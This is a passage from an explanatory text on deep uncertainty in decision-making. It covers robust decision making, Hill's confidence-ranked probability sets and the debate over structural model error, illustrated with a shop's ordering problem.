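Suppose demand for the shop's new product could be 80, 90 and so on up to 140. Each missing unit could cost 2, 4, 6 or 8, because the owner does not know how many disappointed customers would stay away. Combining these values gives 28 possible futures. With an order of 115, the cost exceeds the limit of 40 in seven of them, all with demand of 130 or more. The owner might then find a supplier who can deliver up to 25 extra units at short notice for an additional 1.5 each. This brings the cost at a demand of 140 to 37.5 and keeps the plan within the limit in all 28 futures.

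The search for failures led to a different kind of plan, which the owner had not considered at the start, whereas widening an uncertainty set would have led to a larger order. The method's main strength is suggesting new kinds of plan, which matters most when there are many possible plans and their consequences are hard to foresee without a simulation.

Lempert and David Groves used RDM with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which manages water in part of Southern California. In *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American west* (2010), they report that the agency's existing plan could lead to high costs in futures where rainfall declined a lot, climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Allowing the agency to adapt the plan as conditions changed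 eliminated 72% of the high-cost outcomes. A more ambitious version eliminated more than 80%. It expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, and added investments in efficiency and storm-water capture if monitoring pointed to shortages.

These percentages are shares of the simulated futures, not probabilities. In the shop, adding demands of 150 and 160 to the list would raise the original plan's failures from 7 of 28 to 15 of 36 without any change in the product. The description of where the plan fails is more dependable than the count, but it covers only the quantities the analysts varied and the consequences their model includes.

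### Larger sets for higher stakes

People who cannot settle on one set may still be more confident in a wide set than in a narrow one. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) bases a decision rule on this difference in confidence. In its example, a regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage local maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor considers a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 representative of their views and approves the factory. The project then falls through, and a company asks to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen would reach other farms with the same probability as the fumes, but both the benefits and the potential harm would be a thousand times greater.

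Under maximin with a fixed set of probabilities, the governor must approve the second project too, because multiplying every result by a thousand does not change which option is better. Yet it seems reasonable to hesitate, because the governor was sure enough of the estimate to risk some damaged crops but may not be sure enough to risk a far greater harm.

Hill represents this with two components. The first, a confidence ranking, is a nested family of sets of probability distributions. The decision-maker holds a statement with high confidence if it is true of every distribution in a large set. More precise statements tend to hold only in the smaller sets. The second component, the cautiousness coefficient, assigns a set to each level of stakes, with larger sets for higher stakes. The decision-maker then applies an ordinary rule, such as maximin, to the assigned set. In the version Hill studies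 in detail, the stakes are the worst result an option could bring.

A simplified version of the governor's problem uses an urn of a million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. A large bet wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red. A small bet is one-thousandth the size, winning $10,000 on blue and losing $1 million on red. For the large bet, the governor uses only the known limit of 10,000 red balls. The lowest expected result is a loss of $100,000, so the governor declines. For the small bet, the governor uses the advisers' estimate, and the lowest expected result is a gain of $9,989.90.

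This pattern violates certainty-independence. The criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues can also violate it, but Hill changes the set instead of adding a penalty.

Without data, the sets could come from experts. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, suggests dividing a scientific community into nested groups: a few leading scientists, all full professors, all active researchers, and the whole community. A judgement on which the whole community agrees deserves more confidence than one on which only the leading scientists agree. The decision-maker has to put the sets in order but does not have to attach a number to each level of confidence. Experts can also supply the sets and leave elected officials to decide how much confidence a given decision requires.

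The same idea applies to sets of values. In an ordinary month, the shop's owner might rely on demand being between 90 and 110, and order 106 with a bound of 16. If a large loss would close the shop, the owner might use the earlier interval from 60 to 140 and order 124. It is sensible to require more confidence when the stakes are higher, but this rule doesn't specify how wide the set should be for a given loss. Members of a community can also agree because they have all made the same mistake.

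### Why a range of models is not a bound

Planners without data often collect several models and use the range of their predictions as the uncertainty set. *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) gives reasons to distrust this. The paper is about structural model error, which occurs when a model's equations differ in form from the true ones.

They imagine a pond where r is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A novice predicts next week's value as

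4r(1 − r),

while the true value is

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

From the same starting point, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Since nobody can count the fish exactly, Frigg and colleagues applied both rules to the same 1,024 possible starting values and compared the forecasts. After four weeks the forecasts still agreed fairly well, but after eight they hardly overlapped. The novice gave a high probability to populations that would not occur and a very low one to those that would. The researchers repeated the test with 2,048 different groups of starting values. At eight weeks, the novice's forecast was close to the correct one in about a quarter of cases, and in almost half it was about as wrong as in the first test.

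Running a model from many starting points allows for uncertainty about the starting point, but not for an error in the model's rule, which every run shares. Adding more models may not help either. Frigg and colleagues point out that nobody can list all conceivable models, and that the ones a planner samples need not include a perfect one. The truth may therefore lie outside the range of predictions from ten models. If all ten forecasts for the shop leave out a rival that is about to open, they could agree closely and all be far too high.

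Even forecasts that look good can lose money. Frigg and colleagues simulated a casino where the novice sets the odds from four-week forecasts. They ran the simulation for each of the 2,048 groups of starting values, giving the casino £1 million each time. Most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none lasted much beyond 40, although the gamblers knew no more than the novice did. In one run, the casino survived when the novice set the odds as if no event had a probability below 20%, but a floor of 5% or 10% was too low. The floor works somewhat like a radius, since it allows for outcomes to which the model assigns too low a probability.

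The main published reply is *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017). The "hawkmoth effect" is the damage that small structural errors can do, named by analogy with the butterfly effect. Frigg and colleagues had appealed to structural stability to argue that the pond is typical. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its behaviour only slightly, and they argued that users of nonlinear models should not assume stability without showing it. Nabergall and colleagues object that a system counts as unstable if even one of the models arbitrarily close to it behaves differently. Instability also implies nothing about how large the difference is or how soon it appears. For example, astronomers predict the solar system's behaviour very well even though it is structurally unstable.

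They also deny that the novice's model is close to the truth in a useful sense. They prove that a modeller can add a small amount of any bounded function to such a model and keep the one-week error as small as desired. Some of these additions will ruin the forecast later, but that is no reason to expect real modelling errors to resemble them. They conclude that scientists have to judge case by case, from evidence, whether structural error matters. Frigg and Smith (2022) argue in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail.

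The reply weakens the claim that small structural errors usually ruin forecasts. Frigg and colleagues call their own general case a plausibility argument and say they know of no rigorous proof. But the reply does not show that a range of models bounds what can happen, and Nabergall and colleagues give a good example of the danger. Between seven and ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the coast in 2012, a European forecasting centre's group of simulations accurately predicted that it would hit the New York area, while an American centre's group predicted that it would head out to sea. A city that used the American simulations as its uncertainty set would have excluded the hurricane's actual path.

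Planners can use judgement to widen a range of models, for example by asking experts how far outside it the real quantity could lie. Thompson and Smith, in *Escape from model land*, argue that decisions are more robust when they rest on a best estimate of the real quantity than on an "optimal" figure from an imperfect simulation.

### What the planner supplies instead of a radius

Each method replaces the radius with other inputs, which may be easier or harder to find.

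| Method | What the planner supplies | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Info-gap theory | An estimate, a measure of error and an acceptable result | Demand of 100, error in units, cost of at most 40 |
| RDM | A simulation model, ranges to explore, a definition of failure and alternative plans | Demand from 80 to 140, cost above 40, emergency deliveries |
| Confidence-ranked sets | Nested sets and a rule that links them to the stakes | 90 to 110 in an ordinary month, 60 to 140 if the shop could close |
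| Widened range of models | Several models and an allowance for what they leave out | Forecasts from 95 to 105, plus room for a new rival |

A cost limit, like the target in robust satisficing, is often easier to specify than a radius. Info-gap theory is therefore attractive when there is a natural limit and a reasonable estimate, but a poor choice when the estimate is little more than a placeholder.

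The ranges in RDM can be wide. Extending the interval to 200 automatically changes the order in robust optimisation, whereas in RDM it adds futures in which the plan fails. The owner can then decide whether those futures are believable enough to pay for protection against them. But RDM requires a simulation model, and a structural error in that model affects every future it generates.

Hill's proposal requires the most work from the experts, who have to provide several sets instead of one. It best suits public decisions, where some people are responsible for establishing the facts and others for deciding how much risk to accept.

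All four still require the owner to judge what could happen, but they can make that judgement more specific. For example, an order of 115 stays within the cost limit as long as demand is between 75 and 125. Someone who has sold similar products elsewhere may not know what radius to recommend, but could probably say whether selling more than 125 in a month would be surprising.
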